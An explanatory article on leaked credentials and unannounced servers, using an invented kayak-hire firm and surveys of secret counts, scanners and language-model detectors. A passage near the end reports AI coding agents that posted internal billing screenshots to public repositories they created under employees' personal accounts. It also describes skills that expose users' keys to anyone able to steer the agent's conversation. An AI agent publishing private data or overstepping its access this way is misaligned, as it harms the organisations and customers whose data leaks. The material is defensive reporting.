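# Exposed Secrets and Unlisted Servers When AI Agents Can Read Code and Search the Web

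## What exposed secrets and unlisted servers are

An exposed secret is a password, key or token that its owner has left where outsiders can read it, usually in source code or in the files that a website sends to its visitors. Whoever holds the secret can use it to access a system. An unlisted server is a machine that anyone on the internet can reach but whose address its owner has not announced. A typical example is a test machine that somebody set up for a few weeks and then forgot.

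Organisations create exposed secrets and unlisted servers by accident, in the course of ordinary work. Both can sit untouched for years, because an outsider has to find them and work out what they give access to. That used to take hours of skilled work. AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to pursue a task, now do much of it cheaply. The example of Pellow Boats, an invented small company that makes common mistakes, shows how these exposures happen.

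### A password in the code

Pellow Boats hires out kayaks and takes bookings on its website. Its only developer, Marit, writes the booking program. The program looks up and saves bookings in a database, a separate system that holds customers' names, phone numbers and dates and requires a password. Marit has promised a working version by Friday, and she types the password directly into the code.

The password is now a hard-coded credential, a secret written directly into source code or a configuration file. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this weakness as *CWE-798* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers two forms. In the outbound form, which is Marit's, a program contains the password for another system that it connects to. In the inbound form, a product checks the people logging in against a password built into the product itself. Every copy has the same password,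 so anyone who discovers it can get into every installation, across any number of organisations. The customer's administrators usually cannot change it without altering the program. Marit's password opens only one database, but that database holds the data on all the customers.

Nothing breaks when a developer does this. The program connects and the bookings arrive, so Marit gets no warning. But as MITRE points out, anyone with access to the code now also has access to the password, and can use it to get into the database. Only Marit has that access while the code stays on her laptop.

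### The history keeps the deleted line

Marit keeps her code in a repository, a store of source code that also keeps every earlier version. Programmers use the old versions to undo mistakes or find out who changed a line and when. Marit's repository runs on Git, a widely used program for this purpose. Git's *About Version Control* explains that people who copy a repository receive its full history along with the latest files, so each copy can serve as a backup of the whole.

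In June Marit makes the repository public on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, because a freelancer and two other boat-hire firms want to use her booking calendar. She has forgotten that the password is in the code. In October she notices it, deletes the line and saves the change. Anyone who opens the repository can still read the password in the previous version of the code, which is kept in the history.

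Marit could also try to erase the history, but this would only partly work. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists three places where the old text may survive after an owner rewrites the history: other people's copies, cached pages on GitHub, and pull requests (proposals to merge a change), which still refer to the earlier versions. Marit can't clean other people's copies, but it may not matter who can read the old password once it stops working. GitHub therefore advises owners to first revoke the secret (make it stop working) or rotate it (replace it with a new one and revoke the old one).

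Marit does neither. She believes that deleting the line dealt with the problem, and the database goes on accepting the old password.

### Code that every visitor receives

Secrets also get out through the company's website. Every page, script or other file that a web server gives to any visitor is a public web asset. Some of those assets are programs, and whether a visitor can read a program depends on where it runs.

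Server-side code runs on the website owner's machine, which sends only the results to the visitor. Client-side code runs in the visitor's browser, so the website has to send the code itself. Most client-side code is in JavaScript, the language behind interactive maps, live updates and booking calendars. According to *What is JavaScript?*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, the browser receives this code in its original text form and runs it from that text. A website therefore cannot give visitors a working script without revealing its contents.

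Pellow Boats sends its booking confirmations through an outside email company, which has issued Marit a key. She puts the key in the calendar script, which the website sends to everyone who views the calendar. Any of them can read the key with the tools built into an ordinary browser, even though it feels hidden because it never appears on the screen.

Developers often scramble or compress such scripts, which makes them tiresome to read but doesn't make them safe places for a key. MITRE describes extracting a password as usually very simple, even from compiled programs, which have been translated from text into machine instructions. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes web security guidance. Its checklist item *Client side logic does not contain secrets* has reviewers verify that client-side code contains no secret keys. Marit could meet that requirement by moving the key to her server. The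 calendar script would ask Pellow's server to send a confirmation email, the server would use the key, and the visitor's browser would receive only a notice that the email had been sent.

Not every string that looks like a key is a secret. Publishing a string does no harm if a map company uses it only to identify which website is requesting a map, and it gives its holder no access to anything.

### A server that nobody announced

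The following spring Marit rents a second machine to try out a new version of the booking system. She copies the real bookings onto it, because invented ones never reveal the awkward cases. She tells only the company's owner the address, and no page links to it. She doesn't add a login screen, which seems like wasted effort for two people. The trial ends in May, but the machine keeps running because its rent is a small line on a bill nobody reads closely.

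Marit's server is unlisted, which is easy to confuse with private. A private server sits behind a firewall that discards outside traffic, so a stranger who knows its address still gets no reply. Marit's server replies to everyone, and a stranger who visits its address sees the same list of bookings that she does.

The machine lacks authentication, a check of who is asking before a system answers. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security, defined authentication as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent making a request. It defined authorisation separately, as granting access to certain information. To protect the bookings, Marit's test server would need both a login to establish who the visitor is and a rule about which bookings that person may see.

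Marit made two different kinds of mistake. The database password was always supposed to be secret, but she left it in the wrong place. The test server has no secret protecting it and depends entirely on strangers not knowing where it is. Cipher designers have argued about this kind of protection since the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. It set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The famous one is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English wording from Gantmann and Akhawe's introduction to a reprint, *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Kerckhoffs explained that he was referring not to the key but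 to the material part of the system: the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to use it.

Kerckhoffs reasoned that a cipher system that had to stay secret became less safe as more people held it, even if all of them were loyal. The enemy might capture it at any engagement in which one of them took part. The need for secrecy therefore restricted ciphers to the commanders-in-chief, which defeated the purpose of having them. Kerckhoffs's principle, as people now state it, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

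Another of the six requirements is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like, which Gantmann and Akhawe regard as the part that modern readers tend to forget. It was contentious in 1883. Some military authorities held that a weak cipher was good enough, since wartime orders mattered for only three or four hours and an army could always switch keys. Kerckhoffs disagreed on both counts. A message from the commander of a besieged town might stay important for much longer than a day, and an enemy who had worked out one message could instantly read every later one in the same key. He thought the ability to switch keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the upsets of a long campaign. His warning fits the case of Marit's database password, which she could have changed in minutes but did not.

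The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key. If the message is M and the sender picks key number i, the enciphered text is E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender picked. People usually shorten this assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim.

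Shannon himself raised the objection that real codebreakers often do not know what system they are facing, and he gave two answers. First, assuming that they know it is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect others to find out their system eventually. Second, ignorance of the system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice among the three becomes an extra piece of key to guess.

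That second answer lets us compare the protection from hiding with the protection from a key. If the three types are equally likely, not knowing which one is in use multiplies the codebreaker's uncertainty by three. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The same arithmetic applies to Pellow Boats. Suppose a stranger could think of a thousand plausible addresses for a small company's test machine. The stranger would then need at most a thousand attempts to find the real one. A random password of twenty digits and upper- or lower-case letters has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values.

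Shannon left two kinds of secrecy out of his theory. Privacy systems, such as scrambled speech, require special equipment to recover the message, and he regarded them as a technological problem. Concealment systems, such as invisible ink, hide the fact that a message exists, and he considered them "primarily a psychological problem". An unannounced server is a kind of concealment system. Its safety depends on where other people think to look, which its owner can't calculate or control.

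### Security through obscurity

Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle from ciphers to computer systems and called it open design. They wrote that a protection mechanism "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Friday Star Wars*, 2005). They added that separating the mechanism from the key lets many reviewers inspect the mechanism without weakening it.

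Security through obscurity, the opposite practice, means relying on others not knowing that a thing exists, where it is or how it works. A password also depends on others not knowing it, but it is short, and its owner intends very few people to have it and can replace it the same afternoon if it leaks. Many more people have a server's address, including the hosting company and everyone who has ever used the machine, and the network must have it to deliver traffic. A program's design is known to its developers, including those who have since left, and to anyone who has studied a copy. If the design becomes known, the owner has to rebuild the program to replace it.

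Hiding still has some value. MITRE's *CWE-656*, the catalogue entry for reliance on obscurity, allows it as "one small part of defense in depth", meaning one layer among several, because it can create more work for an attacker. MITRE rates it a significant risk when it is the primary protection. How much work it still creates when AI agents do the searching is mainly an empirical question. MITRE also notes that reliance on obscurity can lead to hard-coded passwords, as happened at Pellow Boats. Marit assumed that nobody would find the test server or read her code, so she left the server open and typed the password into the code.

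### What AI agents changed

Programs called secret scanners have long searched text for strings shaped like passwords, keys or tokens. GitHub advises developers to run one before their code leaves their own machines, and an outsider can run one over any public repository. A scanner only produces a list of strings, so somebody then has to work out which system each string opens, whether it matters, and what else it connects to. MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective at finding hard-coded credentials, but notes that people reading the code by hand may do better, especially where the weakness depends on the program's design or the rules of the business. That reading was the slow and expensive part, and an AI agent can now do it. Given the history of Marit's repository, an agent can flag the deleted line, gather from the surrounding code that the password belongs to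 a database of customer bookings, and learn from a note in an old settings file that a test machine with a copy of those bookings may still be running.

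## How much is exposed, and where

Nobody has a complete count of mistakes like Marit's. Researchers search one kind of place at a time, such as public code, web pages or open servers, and their totals range from about a hundred secrets to tens of millions. Much of the difference comes from what they count. Many of the strings that a secret scanner flags are false positives, such as a made-up password in a manual. Some researchers report every string that passes their filters, while others try each one on the service that issued it and report only those that still work.

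### Public code on GitHub

The largest count of exposed secrets appears in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection. GitGuardian monitors new commits, the changes that developers save to a repository, on public GitHub. It found 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion commits from 2025. That was 34% more secrets than the year before, the largest yearly jump it has recorded. The count excludes secrets from earlier years, and most of those that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

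GitGuardian uses two kinds of detectors. Specific detectors match the format that one service gives its keys, such as a fixed opening of a few letters. Generic detectors find passwords and other secrets with no set format, based on how random a string is and what surrounds it. A machine-learning filter then removes strings that look harmless in context. For the detectors most prone to false positives, GitGuardian counts a secret only if it was valid when it first appeared. It skips this check for its more precise detectors, so the 28.65 million are probable secrets, and not all were confirmed to work.

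Most of the growth in leaked secrets comes from the amount of new code. Public commits rose by 42.7% in the same year, faster than the secrets in them, so the number of secrets per hundred commits fell from about 1.6 to 1.5.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives a stricter count. The company ran its secret scanner, TruffleHog, over a snapshot of 224 million public repositories that was intended for training language models and closed in August 2025. When it tested the results in July 2026, 543,699 different secrets still worked, and half of them had been public for more than two years. The snapshot held only the latest version of each repository's main code, so this kind of search would miss Marit's database password, which survives only in the history.

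GitGuardian's figures per commit show no rise in the leak rate in the last year. Truffle Security argues that the rate keeps climbing. It found 11.6 working secrets per million files last edited in 2025, against 3.7 per million last edited in 2014. This is weaker evidence than GitGuardian's, because the owners of the older secrets have had eleven more years to revoke them. Recent files would therefore contain more working secrets even if the leak rate had stayed the same.

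Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked changes that would add a secret it recognises to a public repository, unless the developer overrides the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognised secrets reach public code. However, 51.8% of the secrets that still worked had formats that the default block does not cover. This gap is hard to close because keys that look alike can carry different risks. For example, a Google Maps key is meant to appear in web pages, but it starts with the same letters as a key for Gemini, Google's AI model. A leaked Gemini key can run up charges on the owner's account.

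Leaks of this kind have happened for years, even among people with technical expertise. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, searched for private key files and the keys of 11 major platforms, and found secrets in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. The security company Wiz later checked 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub*. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, kept administrative keys in a public repository.

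### Private code and workplace chat

Developers are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see. GitGuardian found at least one hard-coded credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It attributes the difference to security through obscurity, because teams assume that a secret in private code does little harm and put off removing it. Marit's repository was internal until June.

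The comparison is imperfect because GitGuardian can search almost any public repository, but an internal one only if the owner gives it access. Organisations that buy secret detection may handle secrets better or worse than others. The gap is wide enough that internal code probably does hold more secrets, but the factor of six may not apply to organisations that have never let anyone scan their code.

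Secrets also leak outside code. Of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 68% involved only code repositories, 4% involved both code and other workplace tools, and 28% involved only the other tools, such as Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (shared documents). An organisation that scans only its code would miss that 28%. People often paste keys into these tools when something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly. Using its own risk score, GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code.

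Outsiders usually can't read a company's internal repositories or chats, but any secrets in them are exposed to everyone with access, including contractors, an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, and any AI agent that an employee has connected to them.

### Web pages

Truffle Security produced an early count of working secrets on web pages. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) searched the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers often use to train language models. Leon found 11,908 secrets in the archive's 2.67 billion pages, counting only those that the relevant service accepted. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, a service for sending marketing emails. Developers had put these keys in forms and scripts that every visitor receives, as Marit did with her email key.

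*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) points out two problems with that count. Common Crawl stores only what a server first sends, not the scripts that load afterwards, so the count misses most of the secrets on modern pages. The count also includes keys that are safe to publish, so it probably overstates the danger of what was found.

Demir and other university researchers searched the front pages of about 10 million popular websites for keys to 14 services. The pages came from a September 2025 archive that records everything a browser loads. The scanner TruffleHog flagged about 2 million strings. The researchers tested these with harmless requests to the services, and 1,748 (0.09%) worked.

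That percentage is easy to misread because the chance that a flagged string works depends heavily on which service it seems to belong to. About 1.9 million of the strings looked like GitHub keys, but only 119 worked, because the scanner's pattern for GitHub also matches tracking codes and file labels that are common on ordinary web pages. The scanner had a similar problem with Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. For the other 12 services combined, about 21% of the strings worked, and for the messaging service Telegram, whose keys have an unmistakable format, 85% did.

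The 119 working GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One key alone opened 3,496 repositories, while others opened none. Demir and colleagues also found keys belonging to a national energy provider and to a bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system.

Most of the keys were in JavaScript files. In 62% of those cases, the key was in a bundle, a single file that a build tool makes by merging many scripts before publication. The tool can copy a key into the bundle from a developer's private settings, where a scan of the source code would not find it. An organisation therefore needs to check the files its website sends out as well as its source code.

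Truffle Security's later searches found many more working secrets than the Common Crawl study, but they covered different material. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working secrets in 6,003 of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and training data. That is nearly twenty times the Common Crawl count, but many of those datasets hold code as well as web pages, so the total does not mean that websites leaked that much more.

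The Hugging Face search does show how far a leak can spread. Most of the secrets had first leaked in a repository, a web page or a chat log, and dataset makers copied them along with the surrounding content. About 44% appeared in more than one dataset. In the most extreme case, somebody pasted a key into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in a public collection of chat logs, and the key spread to 1,131 datasets. It still worked when Ayrey's team checked it, but revoking it would disable every copy.

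### Servers that answer anyone

Some repositories leak without appearing on GitHub. When a developer copies a project folder onto a web server, the copy may include the folder where Git keeps the project's history. Unless someone has configured the server to block access to that folder, a stranger can download the code and every earlier version.

The security company Intruder searched for this mistake at 40 million web addresses whose names suggested that they might hold a repository. Abdullahi (2026) reported the search that August in *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials*, and Steer describes it in *API keys, bank details, disciplinary files*. About 3.5 million of the addresses responded, and 28,000 of those (0.8%) exposed a repository. The rate for the web as a whole could be quite different, because Intruder picked addresses where it expected to find something.

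Not all of the 28,000 repositories contained a secret. Steer lists about 400 keys for Amazon's cloud service, 123 for OpenAI, 107 for the payment company Stripe, 80 for Telegram and 17 for GitHub, along with an unspecified number of others. Many of the keys still worked, but he doesn't say what share. He calls the Stripe keys "live", meaning they were for real payments rather than testing, but only a handful of them were still valid. One of the Amazon keys gave access to a company's attendance records and disciplinary files.

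Other organisations store code or finished programs on their own servers and don't require authentication to access them. GitGuardian found thousands of these servers in 2025. Some ran GitLab, a program for hosting repositories, and others stored Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Together they held 80,000 secrets, about 10,000 of which worked. The share that worked was higher in the Docker images (15%) than on the GitLab servers (12%), probably because the images are closer to what an organisation is running. About 18% of the Docker servers went offline within weeks of GitGuardian's discovery, but some of their secrets still worked.

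A server can also expose customers' data without leaking any password, as Marit's test machine does. AI coding tools have made this mistake easier, because employees with no programming training can now build an internal application and put it online in an afternoon. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported a search by the security company Red Access, which found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with such tools. Most may have been meant for the public. Red Access judged that about 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data.

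### Leaks through AI tools

AI coding agents also write and publish a growing share of ordinary code, and they can leak secrets as they do it. GitGuardian searched for commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author. It found 22 in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. Over the year, 3.2% of these commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

The difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per thousand commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per thousand in December, level with commits by people alone. The 3.2% average for the year can't be higher than the August peak of 3.1%, so GitGuardian may have counted in two different ways, but the downward trend is still clear. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of a new Claude model in late September,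 but changes in how people used the tool could also explain it.

From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as those by people, which left more room for a secret. Per line of code, the agent may never have exposed secrets much more often than human developers did. By December, commit sizes had evened out as well.

Agents also need their own secrets to log in to the services they use. Many developers write these secrets into the configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked. Some official set-up guides encouraged the mistake with examples that put the key directly in the file.

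Other secrets end up in instruction files, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session to learn a project's rules. *The New .env*, a study by the security company Radware, examined about 100,000 of these files from 45,000 public repositories. Radware searched them for anything resembling a secret, had a language model sort the results, and reviewed by hand everything the model marked as real. This left about 100 secrets for outside services and about 300 of low value, such as passwords for a developer's own test database. Of the secrets that Radware could safely test, 60% still worked.

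People typed most of these secrets themselves. Radware traced each one to the commit that introduced it and found any sign of AI authorship in only about 16%. Developers seem to treat an instruction file as a private note to an assistant. They paste in a working key so the agent can run the program, and then they publish the file with the rest of the project.

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that people install to teach an agent a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a large public marketplace and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked secrets. In 107 of these, the developer had published their own secret in the package. Most of the others exposed the secrets of whoever installed them, often because the developer had left in a line of test code that printed a key on the screen.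 An agent's software passes printed text to the language model, so anyone who can influence the conversation may be able to extract the key. The team judged 83 of the 520 to be malicious.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the leaking skills exploitable. They ran the skills with planted fake secrets and watched where these went, but did not report testing the developers' own keys, so the figure does not show how many leaked keys worked. They also found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases of hard-coded credentials, far more than Radware found in instruction files. The two groups studied different kinds of file, and a commit message that mentions an AI tool does not prove that the tool wrote the secret.

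*PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reports a recent series of leaks in which coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations to public GitHub repositories. The developers had asked the agents to show that a change to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts images in a proposed change only through a browser, and the agents were working from a command line, so some posted their screenshots in public repositories instead.

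*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees. An agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen created a public repository under the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team did not notice because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. In 93% of the cases that Glow found, the repositories were under employees' own usernames. At one software company, more than a dozen agents had, within a week, saved this way of uploading images as a skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

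Glow reproduced the behaviour in a test with Claude Code and a version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach images from a private repository, so it created a public one and put them there. It had no malicious instructions and was completing its assigned task.

### How far to trust the counts

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure, including GitGuardian, Truffle Security, Intruder, Radware, Red Access and Glow. Alarming numbers bring them customers, which may influence which figures they put in headlines. Their results still deserve consideration, and several rest on direct tests. The studies by Demir and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are useful checks because university researchers led them, although Demir's team also relied on Truffle Security's scanner.

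Comparisons between years also need care. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025 and improved its filter for false positives. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the new filter, so the 34% rise should be more reliable than a comparison between two old editions of its report. Its narrower claims are less reliable. For example, GitGuardian found 81% more secrets for AI services than in 2024, but it had also added detectors for those services, which may explain some of the rise.

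Testing whether a secret works does not show how much it matters. Many working secrets protect almost nothing. Among the databases that Ayrey could reach with leaked MongoDB logins, the median held only 2.8 megabytes, and many had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects. A researcher may be unable to test a password for a system behind a firewall, but it could still be very useful to an intruder who gets inside. GitGuardian could not validate 1.3 million of its customers' secrets, and it rated 17,000 of those as critical.

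The counts also overlap, since a single key may appear in a repository, on a web page and in a training dataset. Adding them would not give a meaningful total.

| Place | Count | Share tested and found working | Date of data or report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commits on public GitHub | 28.65 million secrets | Partly tested; no overall share | 2025 | GitGuardian |
| Snapshot of 224 million public repositories | 543,699 secrets | All worked; the count excludes the rest | Snapshot August 2025, tested July 2026 | Truffle Security |
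| Internal repositories | 32.2% held at least one secret | No share given | 2025 | GitGuardian |
| Common Crawl web archive | 11,908 secrets | All worked; the count excludes the rest | December 2024 | Leon |
| Front pages of about 10 million websites | 1,748 secrets | All worked, out of about 2 million strings tested (0.09%) | September 2025 | Demir and colleagues |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | 221,303 secrets | All worked; the count excludes the rest | 2026 | Ayrey |
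| Git repositories open on web servers | 28,000 repositories | "Many" keys worked; no overall share | August 2026 | Steer |
| Open GitLab and Docker servers | 80,000 secrets | About 10,000 (12.5%) | 2025 | GitGuardian |
| Items made with AI coding tools | 380,000 reachable, about 5,000 with sensitive data | Not a count of secrets | May 2026 | Axios |
| MCP configuration files | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 (8.8%) | 2025 | GitGuardian |
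| Agent instruction files | About 400 secrets in 100,000 files, 300 of them low-value | 60% of those that could be tested | 2026 | Radware |
| Agent skills | 107 of 17,022 contained the developer's own secret | No test of these secrets reported | February 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Screenshots posted by coding agents | More than 13,000 images | Not a count of secrets | September 2026 | Glow |

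## What AI agents find that ordinary scanners miss

Most counts of exposed secrets start with a secret scanner, so they leave out whatever the scanner misses. Suppose Marit's database password is "kayaks2024". A programmer reading her code would recognise it at once because it appears next to the name of the database and the word "login". A scanner that examines only the string has little evidence that it is a password, so the counts could easily omit it.

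### How a secret scanner works

A scanner first checks text against the fixed formats that many services use for their keys. This is fast and works well for those keys, but someone has to write a pattern for each format.

For secrets with no fixed format, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, named after the same Claude Shannon. If each distinct character i makes up a share pᵢ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

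H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often. A key of twenty different characters scores 4.3. Marit's password, "kayaks2024", scores 2.7 because k, a and 2 each appear twice. The scanner flags strings that score above a chosen threshold. The word "password" scores slightly higher than "kayaks2024", so a threshold low enough to catch Marit's password would also flag a large share of dictionary words.

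Some scanners then test each string they flag on the service that issued it. This works only if the scanner can identify the service from the string and connect to it.

### What scanners miss

A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that are real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. Basak, Cox and colleagues measured both for nine scanners in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023). GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, but its recall was only 6%. Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, came second with 46% precision, and five of the nine had precision below 7%. The tools have changed since 2023, but a scanner that flags only unmistakable formats still raises few false alarms and misses most secrets.

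Ordinary-looking passwords are the most obvious gap in what ordinary scanners detect. Scanners also miss secrets written into sentences, such as a note telling a coding agent which password to use for the test database. Chen and colleagues argue that existing detectors do not cover secrets in the plain-language instructions of agent skills, because they are designed to find secrets that appear as strings in program code.

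Secrets can also be in files that are not plain text. The British Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025) describes an engineer who saved a plan file from Terraform, a program for setting up cloud systems, to a shared repository. The file was compressed, and anyone who unpacked it could read a GitHub token and several other credentials. A person noticed the problem 33 minutes later. The ministry doesn't say whether a scanner had checked the file, but a scanner that searches only plain text would have found nothing in it.

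Some weaknesses don't involve a secret. Suppose Marit later adds a login to the new booking system. To make testing easier, one file skips the login whenever a setting called "trial" is on. A separate settings file turns "trial" on for the live website. Each line is harmless on its own, and neither contains anything that looks like a key. Only someone who reads both files and knows they belong to the same system will realise that the bookings are open to everyone.

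### Why most alerts are false

Scanners also flag many harmless things. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, ran TruffleHog over a large sample of repositories from GitHub and two similar websites, then drew 2,000 of its alerts at random. Two security specialists judged each alert, and a third settled disagreements. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. The rules for GitHub and GitLab keys produced 72.4% of all alerts, and many of those were standard configuration files or the long identifiers Git gives saved versions.

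*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) gives a smaller example from 292,527 lines of code in four open-source projects, where one scanner raised ten alerts, all of them false. Six were copies of a sample database address with "username" and "password" in place of real values. Three were passwords in worked examples, and the last was a list of the characters allowed in web addresses. This scanner raised the fewest alerts per line in the comparison, and Gitleaks raised about six times as many.

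Real secrets are rare among the strings that resemble them, so even a fairly accurate scanner can have low precision. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 candidate strings, 100 are real secrets. A scanner that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 strings, raises 590 alerts. Only 95 of those alerts, or 16%, are correct.

Now suppose that a reader who considers the context goes through the same 10,000 strings. This reader catches only 90 of the real secrets but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the rest, or about 50 strings. About 65% of the resulting 140 alerts are right. In general, if a share p of the candidates are real, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

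precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, f matters far more than r. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the scanner's alerts would take about 98 hours and the reader's about 23. The reader misses five more secrets, which may outweigh the time saved if one of them opens the customer database. But a team with only 30 hours would get through fewer than a third of the scanner's alerts and would probably find about 29 real secrets, compared with 90 from checking all of the reader's alerts.

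### What a language model adds

A language model can act as that reader, judging what a string is for from the names, comments and code around it. "kayaks2024" might be a database password, a discount code or the title of a photo album. If the program assigns it to a variable called "db_password" and then opens a database connection, it is very likely a password. A comment such as "example only, replace before use" suggests that it is a placeholder.

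An AI agent can also open further files to settle a doubtful case. In Argus, the system that Wang and colleagues built, TruffleHog first collects the candidates. An agent then examines each string and discards obvious placeholders and malformed keys. If doubt remains, another agent reads the surrounding text to see whether the key belongs to a tutorial or a test. If that doesn't settle the question, it searches the project for other files that use the key. One candidate was a private key in a file of its own, with no surrounding text. The agent found that a payment program loaded the file and used it alongside a public key from the payment company Alipay, and concluded that the key was real.

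Conventional code analysis can link a secret to the system it opens without a language model. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that follows a password through a program to the database it unlocks. The tool had 92% precision and 90% recall in finding secrets on its own benchmark. But its designers had to specify in advance how code connects a secret to a system. A language model can also infer the connection from a comment, a file name or a sentence in a manual.

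### Tests on collections of code

*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports some of the highest scores in this field. Biringa and Kul used CredData, a public benchmark of 19.5 million lines of code from GitHub in which reviewers had marked 4,583 real credentials. Their system uses BERT or GPT-2, two early language models, to turn each credential into a list of 768 numbers. A small neural network then sorts the credential into one of eight types, such as passwords, private keys or generic tokens.

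Biringa and Kul trained the system on 80% of the credentials, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%. They compared the GPT-2 version with seven existing tools, two of which also use machine learning. The F1 score in the table combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a tool scores well only if both are high.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 classifier | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
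| CredSweeper (machine learning) | 0.916 | 0.807 | 0.858 |
| Gitleaks | 0.525 | 0.244 | 0.333 |
| Gitrob | 0.224 | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| Detect Secrets | 0.141 | 0.381 | 0.206 |
| Shhgit | 0.518 | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| Credential Digger (machine learning) | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| TruffleHog 3 | 0.250 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

Over five random divisions of the data, the GPT-2 version's average F1 was 0.973. The BERT version did much worse, at 0.764.

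The comparison is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the tools were doing different jobs. The seven other tools had to find credentials among millions of lines, and Biringa and Kul took those tools' scores from the benchmark's published results. The GPT-2 classifier received strings already known to be credentials and had to name their type. None of its eight categories means "not a credential", so its precision of 0.998 does not measure how many false alarms it would raise on ordinary code. The study is good evidence that a language model can tell a private key from a password, but weak evidence that it would find either one in a repository.

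Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be misleading here. In the same results, all seven rivals had an accuracy of 0.999, even TruffleHog 3, which found fewer than 1% of the credentials. Nearly every line of code contains no credential, so a tool can be right almost all the time by flagging almost nothing. Precision and recall are better measures for comparing products.

In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to real scanning. They used SecretBench, a benchmark of 97,479 candidate strings extracted from 818 GitHub repositories using 761 patterns. Reviewers had found that 15,084 of these were real secrets. The model received each candidate with a window of 200 characters around it and had to decide whether the candidate was a secret.

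GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, identified secrets with 82% precision and 86% recall when given no examples. Adding a few examples to its instructions raised these to 93% and 95%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card, did poorly at first but outperformed GPT-4o after extra training on labelled secrets. It then recognised 1,463 of 1,500 real secrets and wrongly flagged only 4 of 1,500 harmless strings, taking about a fifth of a second per string. An organisation can run a model this size on its own machines, without sending private code to an AI company.

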